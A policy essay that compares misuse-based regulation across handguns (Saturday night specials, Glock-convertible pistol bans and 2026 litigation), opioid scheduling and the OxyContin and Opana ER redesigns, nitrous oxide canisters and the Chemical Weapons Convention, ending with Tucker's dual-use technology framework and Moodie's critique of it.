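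Saturday night specials are often small-calibre. If criminals who can't get one buy a medium-calibre pistol instead, Braga and Cook's figures imply that their victims' odds of dying will more than double. Banning them could therefore make shootings deadlier, and would then save lives only if it reduced the number of shootings enough to compensate.

### Whether the ban saved lives

The ban seems to have changed which guns Baltimore's criminals used. According to *Design Safety Standards for Handguns in Maryland*, a page by the gun-control organisation Giffords, Jon Vernick and colleagues compared police requests to trace crime guns in Baltimore and fifteen other large cities. Guns banned in Maryland were more than twice as likely to be the subject of a request in the other cities combined as in Baltimore. This is consistent with the law working as intended, but it doesn't show whether criminals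 went without guns or bought better ones.

In a 2002 evaluation that Giffords also cites, Daniel Webster and colleagues used homicide figures from before and after the law to estimate how many killings Maryland would have had without it. Assuming that the law took some time to have an effect, they estimated that it reduced gun homicides by about 9 per cent. They did not find the same reduction when they assumed an immediate effect.

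It is plausible that any effect of the sales ban was delayed, because the ban took effect only in 1990 and left existing handguns, which last for decades, in circulation. Buyers may also have stocked up beforehand. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found limited evidence that sales and prices of assault weapons rise before a ban on them. But trying several starting dates gives a researcher several chances to find a reduction, so the 9 per cent figure is weak evidence on its own.

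GunCite, a gun-rights website opposed to the law, makes a cruder comparison. It reports that the number of gun homicides in Maryland grew by almost 30 per cent between 1988 and 1994, while the national homicide rate grew by 8 per cent. These figures make a large and immediate benefit hard to believe, but they don't show that the law failed, because they compare a count of gun killings with a rate for all killings and make no allowance for anything else that happened in Maryland. Vinnie DeMarco, who had campaigned for the ban, replied that nobody could know how much worse things would have been without it.

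In 2020, RAND classed the evidence on bans of low-quality handguns as inconclusive. Its last scheduled review, published in January, covers 207 studies (RAND, 2026). In it, RAND expresses more confidence that permit-to-purchase laws, which screen buyers but do not regulate gun design, may reduce homicides.

Screening buyers may also be fairer. GunCite cites a 1986 National Institute of Justice study as finding that bans on cheap handguns keep them from the law-abiding poor. This objection concerns *targetedness*, or how much a measure reduces misuse compared with how much it reduces legitimate use. A criminal who expects to profit from a gun can pay more for it or steal one, while someone on a low income who wants protection at home may be unable to pay more and unwilling to steal.

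### Pistols that convert to machine guns

Glock's pistols are accurate, reliable and extremely popular, so they would do well on most of Maryland's nine criteria. The complaint against them is about a feature of the trigger mechanism. A semi-automatic pistol fires once for each pull of the trigger, while a machine gun keeps firing as long as the user holds the trigger down. Criminals have been turning Glock's pistols into machine guns with a small illegal device commonly called a "Glock switch".

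In October 2025 California enacted AB 1127, which prohibits dealers from selling "machinegun-convertible pistols". A pistol falls under the law if it has a particular trigger design and someone could readily convert it into a machine gun by attaching a device, by hand or with common household tools. The law in effect defines these pistols by how easily they can be misused, and a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the dealer or the buyer intended to convert one.

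The ban has large exceptions. A court order quoted in *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion* (Edwards, 2026), an article on a gun-rights site, lists several. Californians may keep the pistols they own, dealers may sell stock they received before 1 January 2026, and private owners may sell to each other through a dealer.

Federal law already forbids people to make or possess unregistered machine guns, but the ban's supporters argue that people keep converting pistols anyway. The switch used to convert a pistol is small and easy to hide, whereas the pistol is a branded product sold through licensed shops, and its manufacturer can change the design. A redesign by one company might prevent more conversions than thousands of police searches.

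In late 2025 Glock announced that it would discontinue many of its models and introduced a revised range, the V series. The company said it was simplifying its catalogue, but many people in the gun trade saw the change as a response to switches. The old trigger design is hard to defend if the new pistols shoot as well and are much harder to convert. But if criminals find another way to convert them, lawful buyers will have lost their preferred models for very little benefit.

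The main objection is that the law burdens people who have never converted a gun and never will. A Los Angeles resident who wants a standard Glock for home defence can't buy a new one from a dealer because someone else might commit a serious crime with the same model. The objection is stronger here than it was for Saturday night specials, because everyone agrees that a Glock has legitimate uses.

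### The 2026 lawsuits

In early July 2026 the Justice Department (2026) sued California over AB 1127 and its roster of approved handguns. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that California "cannot ban the most popular type of handgun in America". The department relied on Section 12601, a statute that lets it sue governments whose law-enforcement officers engage in a pattern of depriving people of their rights.

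Judge Monica Ramirez Almadani refused to block the law while the case continued. She accepted that the claim about access to Glocks might have merit, but called the use of Section 12601 novel and "not obviously sound". She also found that the department had not shown irreparable harm, because the exceptions still let Californians acquire the pistols. Her order, which Edwards reported on 10 July, left the law in force without deciding whether it is constitutional.

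Glock and a trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, sued to challenge Connecticut's ban on the sale of convertible pistols under the Second Amendment, the constitutional right to keep and bear arms. On 30 September, Judge Kari Dooley temporarily blocked the ban (Dwyer, 2026, *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*; Hutchison, 2026, *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*). She applied the test from *Bruen*, a 2022 Supreme Court case. If the text of the Second Amendment covers what a law restricts, the law is presumed unconstitutional unless the government shows that it fits the country's history of firearms regulation. Connecticut conceded that the text covers what its law restricts, and Dooley found that the state had not shown that the law fits that history.

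Dooley also objected to the cut-off date, saying the state had not adequately explained why a pistol made on 30 September 2026 needed no regulation when an identical one made a day later was dangerous enough to restrict. The ordinary policy explanation is that governments often regulate new products and leave old ones alone, as Maryland did when it required built-in safety locks on handguns that dealers sold from 2003. The California judge thought exemptions strengthened the state's case because they reduced the harm to buyers, while the Connecticut judge thought they made the danger look less serious than the state claimed.

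Maryland now also has a ban, which a federal judge has temporarily left in place, according to Edwards's *Federal Judge Keeps Maryland's Glock Ban in Place for Now* (2026), published on 6 October. New York has a similar ban, and Edwards's *New Lawsuit Filed Against New York's Glock Ban* (2026) describes an August challenge based on the Second Amendment and on how commonly people own these handguns. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, has promised to keep defending his state's law. These early rulings decide only whether the states may enforce their bans while the litigation continues.

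The Supreme Court may change the rules before any of these cases finishes. In late November NRA-ILA reported that oral argument was days away in *Viramontes v. Cook County*, a challenge to a ban on "assault weapons", a label that mostly covers semi-automatic rifles with military-style features. The gun-rights lawyer Kostas Moros pointed out that a federal appeals court, in accepting an assault-weapons ban, had mentioned the Glock 17 as an alternative still available to buyers. That justification for the ban becomes weaker if the state bans the Glock too.

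### One feature and an illegal change

When one feature of a popular product makes an illegal change easy, whether a state should ban the product depends heavily on what honest buyers would lose. Whether a workable redesign exists therefore matters more than the fact that nearly all owners are law-abiding. As an invented example, suppose that dealers in a state sell 100,000 convertible pistols a year and that criminals eventually convert 50 of them. A ban that prevents all 50 conversions affects about 2,000 lawful buyers for each one. If those buyers can get a redesigned pistol that is worth only $20 less to them, the ban costs them $40,000 per conversion prevented. If they have no good alternative and each loses $500 of value, it costs them $1 million.

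They also assume that the ban works, which Maryland's experience with cheap handguns gives some reason to doubt. Criminals can convert any of the pistols already in circulation, so a sales ban would probably take years to have much effect. A narrower law could require manufacturers to remove the feature by a certain date and let them sell everything else. AB 1127 comes fairly close to this, because its definition covers a particular trigger design and leaves out pistols that nobody can readily convert.

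The courts are not doing a cost-benefit analysis, in which a pistol's popularity would count both for and against banning it. A best-selling pistol gives criminals more guns to convert, but a ban on it affects more honest buyers. The Justice Department and the challengers in New York read the Second Amendment as making popularity count only in the gun's favour. On that reading, Glock's sales protect the old trigger design even if a safer one would burden its customers very little.

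## Opioid pills: measuring abuse potential and redesigning the product

Maryland's handgun board grades guns mainly by their design. The federal Controlled Substances Act of 1970 does something similar for drugs, sorting them into five schedules largely by their "potential for abuse", with the tightest controls on Schedule I. *Abuse* here means taking a drug for its effects on the mind rather than for treatment. Unlike someone who misuses a gun, someone who crushes a painkiller to get high usually doesn't want to harm anybody and is usually the one who gets hurt.

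### How American law grades drugs

The U.S. Code (2024) requires officials to consider eight factors before they add a drug to the schedules or remove it:

1. its actual or relative potential for abuse
2. the scientific evidence of its effects on the body
3. the general state of scientific knowledge about it
4. its history and current pattern of abuse
5. how widespread, long-lasting and serious the abuse is
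6. the risk to public health
7. how far it causes psychological or physical dependence
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on the schedules

The health secretary evaluates the science and medicine, and the Attorney General, acting through the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), makes the decision. The secretary's recommendations bind the Attorney General on scientific and medical matters. If the secretary recommends leaving a drug uncontrolled, the Attorney General cannot control it.

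Officials then make three findings, which determine the schedule.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Safety or dependence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety even under medical supervision | Heroin |
| II | High | Yes, sometimes with severe restrictions | Abuse may cause severe dependence | Oxycodone |
| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Ketamine |
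| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited dependence compared with III | Diazepam (Valium) |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited dependence compared with IV | Some cough medicines with codeine |

Heroin (Schedule I) and oxycodone (Schedule II) both have a high potential for abuse, and the main difference between their schedules is accepted medical use. The eight factors don't include a drug's benefits, which count only through the finding on medical use, so a drug's schedule doesn't measure its net harm. The Act also excludes alcohol and tobacco, although each kills a great many Americans.

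### How marijuana's grade can change

Congress didn't define "currently accepted medical use". In 1992 the DEA adopted a five-part test, whose requirements included acceptance by qualified experts and well-controlled studies proving that the drug works. Marijuana failed this test in 2016. The DEA held that a drug without an accepted medical use had to stay in Schedule I, no matter how its potential for abuse compared with that of other drugs.

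In 2023 the health department applied a looser test. Licensed practitioners had to have widespread experience of the drug's medical use under state programmes, and at least one use had to have some credible scientific support. Marijuana passed, and the department recommended Schedule III. The number of states with medical programmes had changed, but the plant hadn't become any safer, and much of the marijuana on sale was stronger than it had been decades earlier.

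Moving marijuana to Schedule III is still only a proposal. DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026) links to transcripts of 11 days of hearings. In August the government filed a 50-page closing argument asking Judge Derek Julius to recommend the change. Hasse's *Marijuana Rescheduling* (2026) reports that this argument mentions the DEA's own pharmacologist once, while the opponents' brief cites her 25 times.

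A federal watchdog then reported "gaps" in how the government evaluates controlled substances. Julius refused to reopen the hearing for more testimony but allowed further briefs about the report (Angell (2026), in *DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing*). The DEA replied that the report did not undermine its proposal. Both sides had filed their final briefs by 6 November, and Julius had not yet ruled (Angell (2026), in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*).

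### Measuring how much people like a drug

Several of the eight factors concern how people have already used a drug, so they don't help with a new one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore often expects the maker of a drug that acts on the brain to run a *human abuse potential study* before the agency approves it.

The volunteers are healthy adults who take similar drugs recreationally but aren't dependent on them. People with no such experience often find opioids unpleasant, so they would make a risky drug look unappealing. In a preliminary session, the volunteers must show they can tell a known drug from a placebo. Each volunteer then takes every treatment in a random order, with a break between sessions, and neither the volunteers nor the staff know which treatment is which. The treatments usually include a placebo, several doses of the new drug and a comparator, which is a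 drug with similar effects and a known record of abuse.

After each dose, the volunteers repeatedly rate how much they like the drug at that moment. On the usual "drug liking" scale, 0 means strong disliking, 50 means neither liking nor disliking, and 100 means strong liking. Researchers compare the peak scores. If the comparator doesn't score clearly higher than the placebo, the study has failed, and researchers can conclude little about the new drug. Volunteers also say later whether they would take the drug again, since a strong early high can give way to nausea.

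The same method works for a redesigned pill. In an invented example, volunteers snort powder from an old painkiller and from a version that is harder to crush. The average peak scores are 86 for the old pill, 68 for the new one and 51 for a placebo. The redesign has made snorting less enjoyable, but the volunteers still like the new pill a good deal more than the placebo.

These studies can't predict how many people will abuse a drug once it is on sale. The volunteers take a fixed dose by a route the researchers chose, and they don't pay for it. They can't experiment for weeks or learn tricks from other users. People who are already dependent on opioids don't take part, although they may be the most determined users. Most importantly, a volunteer who dislikes the new pill can't buy something else instead. In Morrow's model, a liking score measures something close to the gain from abusing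 the pill, but it doesn't measure the value of the alternatives.

### The OxyContin redesign

Purdue Pharma introduced the painkiller OxyContin in 1996. Doctors had used its active ingredient, the opioid oxycodone, since 1917, but its slow-release formula was new. Each pill released the drug over 12 hours, so it had to contain a lot of it. OxyContin pills contained 10 to 80 milligrams of oxycodone, compared with 2.5 to 10 in Percocet, an older oxycodone pill, according to *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018).

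Anyone who crushed an OxyContin pill got 12 hours' worth of oxycodone at once. The FDA had expected slow release to make the drug less attractive to abuse. Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, quote the original label, which stated that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". The 12-hour dose let patients take pills less often, but it also made each pill much more valuable to someone who wanted to get high.

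Purdue pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading the public about OxyContin's risks and paid more than $600 million. Less than six months later, it applied to sell a pill that was harder to crush. The new version turned into a gummy substance instead of a fine powder, so it was much harder to snort or inject. The FDA approved it in April 2010. Purdue stopped shipping the old pill on 5 August without telling the public and began shipping the new one four days later, at the same price.

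The redesign seemed very well targeted because it made the pill much harder to crush while giving the same pain relief to patients who swallowed it whole. It could not stop anyone from swallowing too many pills, and some users found ways around it. In 2013 the FDA let Purdue state on the label that the design was expected to reduce abuse by snorting and injecting, according to *Protocol*, a published plan for a study of overdoses after the change.

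Alpert, Powell and Pacula report in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018) that the share of Americans reporting non-medical use of OxyContin in a national survey fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. But deaths involving heroin, which had been fairly stable for a decade, more than tripled over the same four years, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

### Two estimates of the shift to heroin

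Heroin deaths could have risen after 2010 for other reasons, such as cheaper heroin or stricter prescribing. To separate the effect of the redesign from nationwide changes, Alpert and colleagues compared states. Before the redesign, the share of people who abused OxyContin in a year ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. If the redesign pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have grown most in the states where that share had been highest.

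They combined the survey with death records from 1999 to 2013. In slightly simplified notation, their model is

*D*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ + *b*ₜ + *k*ₜ × *M*ₛ + error

where *D*ₛₜ is the heroin death rate in state *s* and year *t*, and *M*ₛ is the state's rate of OxyContin abuse before the redesign. The term *a*ₛ captures lasting differences between states, and *b*ₜ captures whatever happened to the whole country in a given year. The important term is *k*ₜ, which measures how much higher heroin deaths were in year *t* for each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin abuse, compared with 2009.

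Before 2010, *k*ₜ was close to zero, so heroin deaths were no more common and grew no faster in states with a lot of OxyContin abuse than in other states. It rose sharply after the redesign. In a version of the model that allows for earlier trends, each extra percentage point of OxyContin abuse was associated with 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. By that estimate, the gap in OxyContin abuse between Rhode Island and Illinois implies a difference of about two deaths per 100,000, when the average state had previously had about one. The estimate rose to 3.6 when Alpert and colleagues controlled for states' abuse of painkillers in general, which suggests that OxyContin abuse was not merely a marker of wider painkiller abuse.

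Extrapolating to the whole country, they calculate that the redesign may have caused up to 80 per cent of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This is an upper estimate and less certain than the comparison between states. They find no effect on total overdose deaths, because the changes in heroin deaths and in deaths from other opioids largely cancelled out.

Evans and colleagues focused on timing. For each possible date between 2009 and 2011, they fitted one curve to the data before it and another to the data after it, then picked the date at which the trend changed most. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, the month of the redesign, and heroin deaths began climbing in September. Shipments of seven other opioids showed no comparable downturn, which makes a general crackdown on painkillers a less likely explanation. The survey data on recreational use and the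 insurance records of heroin poisonings were too noisy to establish a change in trend.

They also divided states into four groups by how much oxycodone and how much heroin people had used before the redesign. Heroin deaths rose fastest where both had been common, and the combined death rate from heroin and other opioids did not fall there. The combined rate grew more slowly after the redesign in the other three groups, including states with a lot of oxycodone use but little heroin use. This is good evidence that the effect of a redesign depends on what other drugs are available nearby.

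Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the redesign prevented. This conclusion is stronger than their national result, which only failed to rule out one-for-one replacement. A small reduction in total deaths would be hard to detect in such data.

A redesign can reduce the number of people abusing drugs without reducing deaths if some users switch to heroin, which is more dangerous. Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.15 per cent of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5 per cent of heroin users. Suppose a redesign makes 100,000 people give up painkillers, which prevents 150 deaths a year. If 30,000 of them take up heroin, 150 of the new heroin users will die each year, so total deaths stay the same even though 70,000 people have stopped using either drug.

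### Doubts about the estimates

Zhang and Guth argue that the earlier researchers were wrong to blame OxyContin. Those researchers couldn't separate sales of OxyContin from sales of other oxycodone, which became possible when the *Washington Post* won a court order releasing records of every pain pill sold in the United States. OxyContin made up 68 per cent of oxycodone sales by weight in 2002, but only 18 per cent in 2006, after Purdue lost its patent rights. Generic oxycodone was widely available, and people could still crush it after 2010.

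Zhang and Guth studied 379 metropolitan areas. They estimated each area's exposure to OxyContin and to generic oxycodone by multiplying local sales of each in 2009 by the share of people in the state who had ever abused it. They calculate that generic oxycodone replaced about 68 per cent of the lost OxyContin sales in areas with a lot of OxyContin abuse. Generic exposure predicted later heroin deaths, but OxyContin exposure did not. An area one standard deviation above the average in generic exposure had a 40.8 per cent larger rise in heroin deaths by 2012, relative to 2009. When they left generic oxycodone out of the calculation, OxyContin seemed responsible, as in the earlier studies.

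This is a serious objection, but their measure of generic abuse is indirect. The national survey didn't ask about generic oxycodone, so they used answers about Percocet and two similar brands, reasoning that many people call any oxycodone pill a "Perc". The two kinds of abuse also tend to occur in the same places, so their effects are hard to separate. A slow shift from generic pills to heroin also doesn't easily explain why heroin deaths turned upwards in September 2010.

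Florida's crackdown on "pill mills" is another complication. These clinics prescribed and sold opioids on the spot, often to visitors from other states, and received many of the oxycodone shipments that went to Florida in 2009, which made up a quarter of the country's total. Evans and colleagues found that most of the crackdown took effect only in late 2011, after heroin deaths had begun to rise. They estimate that the crackdown explains at most 25 per cent of the later increase in heroin deaths in the states whose residents used the clinics.

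In West Virginia, the timing of the shift towards heroin and fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, seems to match the 2011 peak in total pill shipments more closely than the 2010 redesign of OxyContin, though both may have contributed. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* (Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested both dates against 9,419 opioid deaths in the state between 2005 and 2020. The study covers one state with unusually heavy prescribing, and toxicology reports can't show whether oxycodone in a body came from OxyContin or a generic pill.

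*Increases in Heroin Overdose Deaths*, which covers 28 states from 2010 to 2012, found that death rates from heroin and prescription opioids tended to move in the same direction. If people had simply switched from pills to heroin, we would expect heroin deaths to have risen most where prescription opioid deaths fell most. The finding doesn't refute the estimates, since a local drug problem can push up both rates, but it suggests that the redesign was only one of several causes of the rise in heroin deaths.

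Later evidence makes the redesign look worse. Evans and colleagues had hoped that fewer people would start on opioids, and calculated that this might eventually prevent about 120 deaths a year. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found instead that places where OxyContin abuse had been more common before the redesign later had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl and even cocaine. They conclude that the redesign helped illegal drug markets grow and raised overdose deaths overall. Between 2009 and 2017, overdose deaths rose by 27 per 100,000 people in the ten worst-affected states and by less than one in the ten least affected, according to NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*.

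Powell and Pacula also measure exposure by OxyContin abuse, so Zhang and Guth's objection applies to them too. The redesign probably pushed some people to heroin, but it is less likely to have caused most of the epidemic. The studies agree more about overdose deaths. Alpert and colleagues, Evans and colleagues, and Zhang and Guth all looked for a national fall in the first few years after the redesign, and none found one.

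### Opana ER

Some people who stopped using OxyContin switched to other prescription opioids. Lundstrom and colleagues cite a large study of people screened for substance misuse, in which oxymorphone use rose after the OxyContin redesign while heroin use did not change significantly. Oxymorphone is the active ingredient of Opana ER, a slow-release painkiller from Endo Pharmaceuticals.

Endo brought out its own crush-resistant pill, a new version of Opana ER, in 2012. It was harder to snort, but in 2013 the FDA refused to let Endo advertise it as abuse-deterrent, partly because early data suggested that a growing share of users were injecting it. In 2015 an HIV outbreak infected more than 180 people in rural Scott County, Indiana, where many people injected Opana ER and shared needles. The FDA also linked injecting the pill to hepatitis C and a serious blood disorder.

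A study of how much users liked snorting the powder could have made this redesign look successful. A laboratory score for one route does not measure how many users will switch to another, and injection is generally more dangerous than snorting because it can spread infections.

In March 2017 the FDA's outside advisers voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of the redesigned pill no longer outweighed its risks. In June the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the pill, the first time the agency had sought to remove an opioid from sale because of the consequences of abuse. Endo agreed in July.

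Opana ER was still about as useful a painkiller as before for patients who swallowed it as directed, and the FDA did not claim otherwise. The FDA had traditionally judged a medicine mainly by its effects on patients who followed the label, but much of the harm from Opana ER fell on people who had never had a prescription. The agency weighed that harm against the benefit to patients. In July 2017, a National Academies committee that the FDA had commissioned recommended that it do this for opioids generally, considering the effects on patients' households and communities as well as on patients themselves.

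Pain patients could object that they were losing a medicine because other people misused it, much as lawful buyers of Glocks object to bans on convertible pistols. The objection was fairly weak here because patients had good substitutes, including generic versions of the original Opana ER. It would be much stronger if the drug were the only one that worked for some patients. The FDA's decision also, oddly, removed the crush-resistant pill while leaving crushable ones on sale. This makes sense if the redesign had moved users to a more dangerous way of taking the drug, though people could still abuse the generics.

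Taking Opana ER off the market was a more promising remedy than withdrawing the new OxyContin would have been. People were injecting Opana ER itself, so its removal took away the product that was harming them. Most of the harm that researchers attribute to the OxyContin redesign came from heroin and fentanyl, which would have remained available if the new pill had been withdrawn.

### Nitrous oxide in large flavoured canisters

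Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, is an anaesthetic that cooks also use to whip cream. People inhale it for a brief high, and heavy use can cause lasting nerve damage by interfering with vitamin B12. It isn't on the federal drug schedules in the United States, so its packaging has received more attention than its potential for abuse.

Home cooks usually buy the gas in small steel cartridges holding 8 grams, each enough for about half a litre of cream. More recently, companies such as Galaxy Gas have sold much larger canisters, some in sweet flavours. A 600-gram canister holds as much gas as 75 cartridges and could whip nearly 40 litres of cream. A busy café might use that much, but hardly any household would. The flavouring is even harder to justify for kitchen use, because a cook can add fruit or vanilla to the cream, whereas someone inhaling the gas tastes the flavouring directly. Bright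 packaging and popularity on social media add to the impression that many of the intended customers aren't cooks.

These features make inhaling cheaper and more pleasant but do little for cooking. The design therefore favours misuse far more clearly than OxyContin's did, because OxyContin's slow release benefited patients.

Governments have mostly restricted nitrous oxide and its sale, not the canister's features. The Netherlands banned recreational sale and possession in January 2023. Britain made the gas a Class C drug in November 2023, which made it a crime to possess it with the intent of inhaling it for its effects. Cooks and hospitals may still use it, so the police have to work out why somebody has a canister. Louisiana banned most retail sales in 2024. In March 2025 the FDA warned Americans not to inhale the gas from canisters of any size and named several flavoured brands. In November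 2025 the German parliament voted to ban online sales, vending-machine sales and sales to minors.

A rule against flavours and large retail canisters would be narrower than any of these bans. Home cooks could still buy 8-gram cartridges, and cafés could buy in bulk from trade suppliers. People who inhale the gas could go back to the cartridges they used before large canisters appeared, but they would need 75 to get the same amount.

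## Chemicals with peaceful and military uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and now covers nearly every country, bans any toxic chemical held for a prohibited purpose. Like Britain's law on nitrous oxide, it depends on the chemical's intended use. It also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which determine how closely governments and inspectors watch them.

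### The purpose rule

The treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose chemical action on living things can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm a person or an animal. This includes chlorine, many pesticides and many medicines, so an outright ban would be impractical. Instead, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless someone has it for a permitted purpose, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a guide from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty. The same rule applies to precursors, the ingredients used to make toxic chemicals.

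DOSH's *Risalah Konvensyen Pensenjataan Kimia* (2025), a leaflet from Malaysia's workplace-safety department, reproduces the treaty's list of permitted purposes:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that have nothing to do with chemical weapons and don't rely on toxicity in warfare, such as rocket fuel
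- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

So police may fire tear gas at rioters, but an army that fires the same canister at enemy soldiers is using a chemical weapon.

Lawyers call this rule the *general purpose criterion*. *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the disarmament website The Trench, points out that the treaty prohibits by default and that the rule also covers chemicals nobody has developed yet. A chemist who invents a new nerve agent is therefore subject to the ban even if the substance isn't on a list.

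The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates a chemical according to what its holder intends to do with a particular batch, whereas some other laws regulate a tool according to its main purpose. Filling a bomb with chlorine is therefore prohibited, even though nearly all the world's chlorine goes to peaceful uses.

Inspectors can't see what the holder of a chemical intends to do with it. The treaty partly deals with this by requiring the chemical's type and quantity to fit its stated purpose. A waterworks that uses 20 tonnes of chlorine a year has a good explanation for storing a few tonnes, but a militia with no water to treat doesn't. This requirement helps much less when the holder has a real peaceful use for the chemical and also plans to divert some of it.

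### Three schedules

According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules identify chemicals for *verification*, meaning declarations by governments and visits by inspectors. They do not define chemical weapons. The criteria for each schedule are based on both how dangerous a chemical is and how much legitimate use it has.

| Schedule | Danger | Legitimate demand | Example | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
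| 1 | A past chemical weapon, or a high risk of becoming one | Little or none | Nitrogen mustards | A country may hold at most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined |
| 2 | Significant risk | Some, but no large-scale commercial production | Thiodiglycol | Sites must declare it above one tonne a year |
| 3 | A past chemical weapon, or some other risk | May include large-scale commercial production | Phosgene | Sites must declare production above 30 tonnes a year |

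Nitrogen mustards are blister agents, but doctors adopted one as an early cancer drug. Patients need tiny amounts, so a country can meet its medical demand and stay far below the limit of one tonne per country. PreventionWeb's *Chemical Warfare Agents* notes that thiodiglycol is an ingredient in pen ink and also a precursor of mustard agents. The same limit would be a serious problem for ink makers, so they may use as much thiodiglycol as they need but have to report it.

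Phosgene probably killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, but it is in the most lightly controlled schedule because manufacturers use enormous quantities of it to make plastics. The UK government's guide for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), gives a threshold of 30 tonnes, below which producers don't have to do the paperwork. A chemical's schedule is therefore a poor measure of how deadly it is. Chlorine isn't in any schedule, although attackers have used it as a weapon in Syria.

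American drug law also considers legitimate use, but mostly as a yes-or-no question of whether a drug has an accepted medical use. The Convention's criteria distinguish between no demand, modest demand and mass production. This makes its controls better targeted, but it also means that the largest stocks of dangerous chemicals get the least attention per tonne.

Trade rules follow the same pattern. Members of the treaty may send Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals only to other members. According to the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, they may send Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member if the recipient certifies the end use and promises not to pass the chemicals on. Few countries remain outside the treaty, so these rules now affect little trade.

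Routine inspections are cooperative and check whether a site's declaration is accurate. If a government suspects another of cheating, it can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in that country at very short notice, and the other government may not refuse. Members must make the treaty's prohibitions crimes under their own law, so the purpose rule applies to companies and individuals too. They must also adopt "necessary measures" to keep all toxic chemicals in peaceful use, which gives them a reason to guard chlorine even though no schedule lists it.

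### Tucker's framework

The schedules apply to substances, which inspectors can weigh and count. Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, thought this approach was no longer enough, because technology also includes know-how, and much of the relevant knowledge was spreading around the world without any equipment. For a book he edited before his death in 2011, Tucker asked experts to assess new technologies by a common method (Tucker (2012), in *Innovation, dual use, and security*).

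The experts first rated the risk of misuse by four measures:

- *accessibility*, or how easily someone could get hold of the technology
- *ease of misuse*, or how much skill it would take to do harm with it
- *magnitude*, or how much harm misuse could do
- *imminence*, or how soon misuse could happen

They then rated how easy the technology was to govern. This depended on its maturity, how many scientific disciplines it combined, whether it was mainly hardware or information, how fast it was advancing, and how far it had spread internationally. For example, hardware is generally easier to control than information, and a technology that a few firms sell is easier to control than one in use everywhere. Each rating was high, medium or low.

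Assessing risk and governability separately is useful because a very dangerous technology may be nearly impossible to regulate, and a government might then do better to spend its effort elsewhere. Of the fourteen current technologies in the book, only chemical microprocessing devices scored high on both. These miniature reactors control chemical reactions precisely, which makes production safer, cheaper and less wasteful. But a very small plant could also use them to make chemicals for weapons without attracting attention. Because the devices are hardware, governments have a physical product to regulate, and Tucker and his co-author Kirk Bansak made them the top priority.

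Five other technologies had a mix of high and medium scores: the synthesis of viral genomes, protein engineering, psychoactive drugs, the synthesis of peptides that regulate the body, and combinatorial chemistry, which produces and tests large numbers of compounds at once.

Much of the discussion of ease of misuse concerned the difference between explicit knowledge, which a novice can follow from written instructions, and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from years in a laboratory. Robert Hunt Sprinkle (2013), in a review that shares the book's title, understands the book's contributors to imply that almost any terrorist group would find these technologies far beyond its abilities without help from a state or a company. Tucker acknowledged that experts disagreed about how much tacit knowledge matters for security.

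Tucker's ease of misuse is an absolute measure, like the test in the 2023 US order on AI, so a high score doesn't show that a technology is easier to misuse than to use well. Protein engineering could get the same score whether making a new medicine with it took an afternoon or ten years.

### Moodie's objections

Michael Moodie, a former assistant director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, admired the book but doubted some of its method. In his review, *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, published by the Arms Control Association, he observes that the ratings had to be subjective. The contributors discussed them as a team, which makes them more trustworthy than one person's opinion, but an equally expert group might have rated the same technologies differently. Tucker and Bansak wanted a new government body, perhaps in the White House, to set priorities using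 the framework, so a different panel's ratings could have led to different priorities for funding and regulation.

Moodie's more interesting objection is that Tucker oversimplified the problem by presuming that some people have malign intent. Tucker wrote that intent is crucial to whether anyone misuses a technology, but he left it out of the ratings because assessing it would require speculation about people's motives. Moodie cites one of the book's historical chapters against this approach.

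That chapter, by Caitríona McLeish and Brian Balmer, is about Britain's development of V-agents, a family of extremely toxic nerve agents. They grew out of Amiton, an insecticide that is now in Schedule 2. A network of people in government and industry had to deliberately turn the farm product into a military one, because its toxicity alone did not make it a weapon. Moodie concludes that misuse is never inevitable, and asks why the framework should then assume the malign intent that misuse requires.

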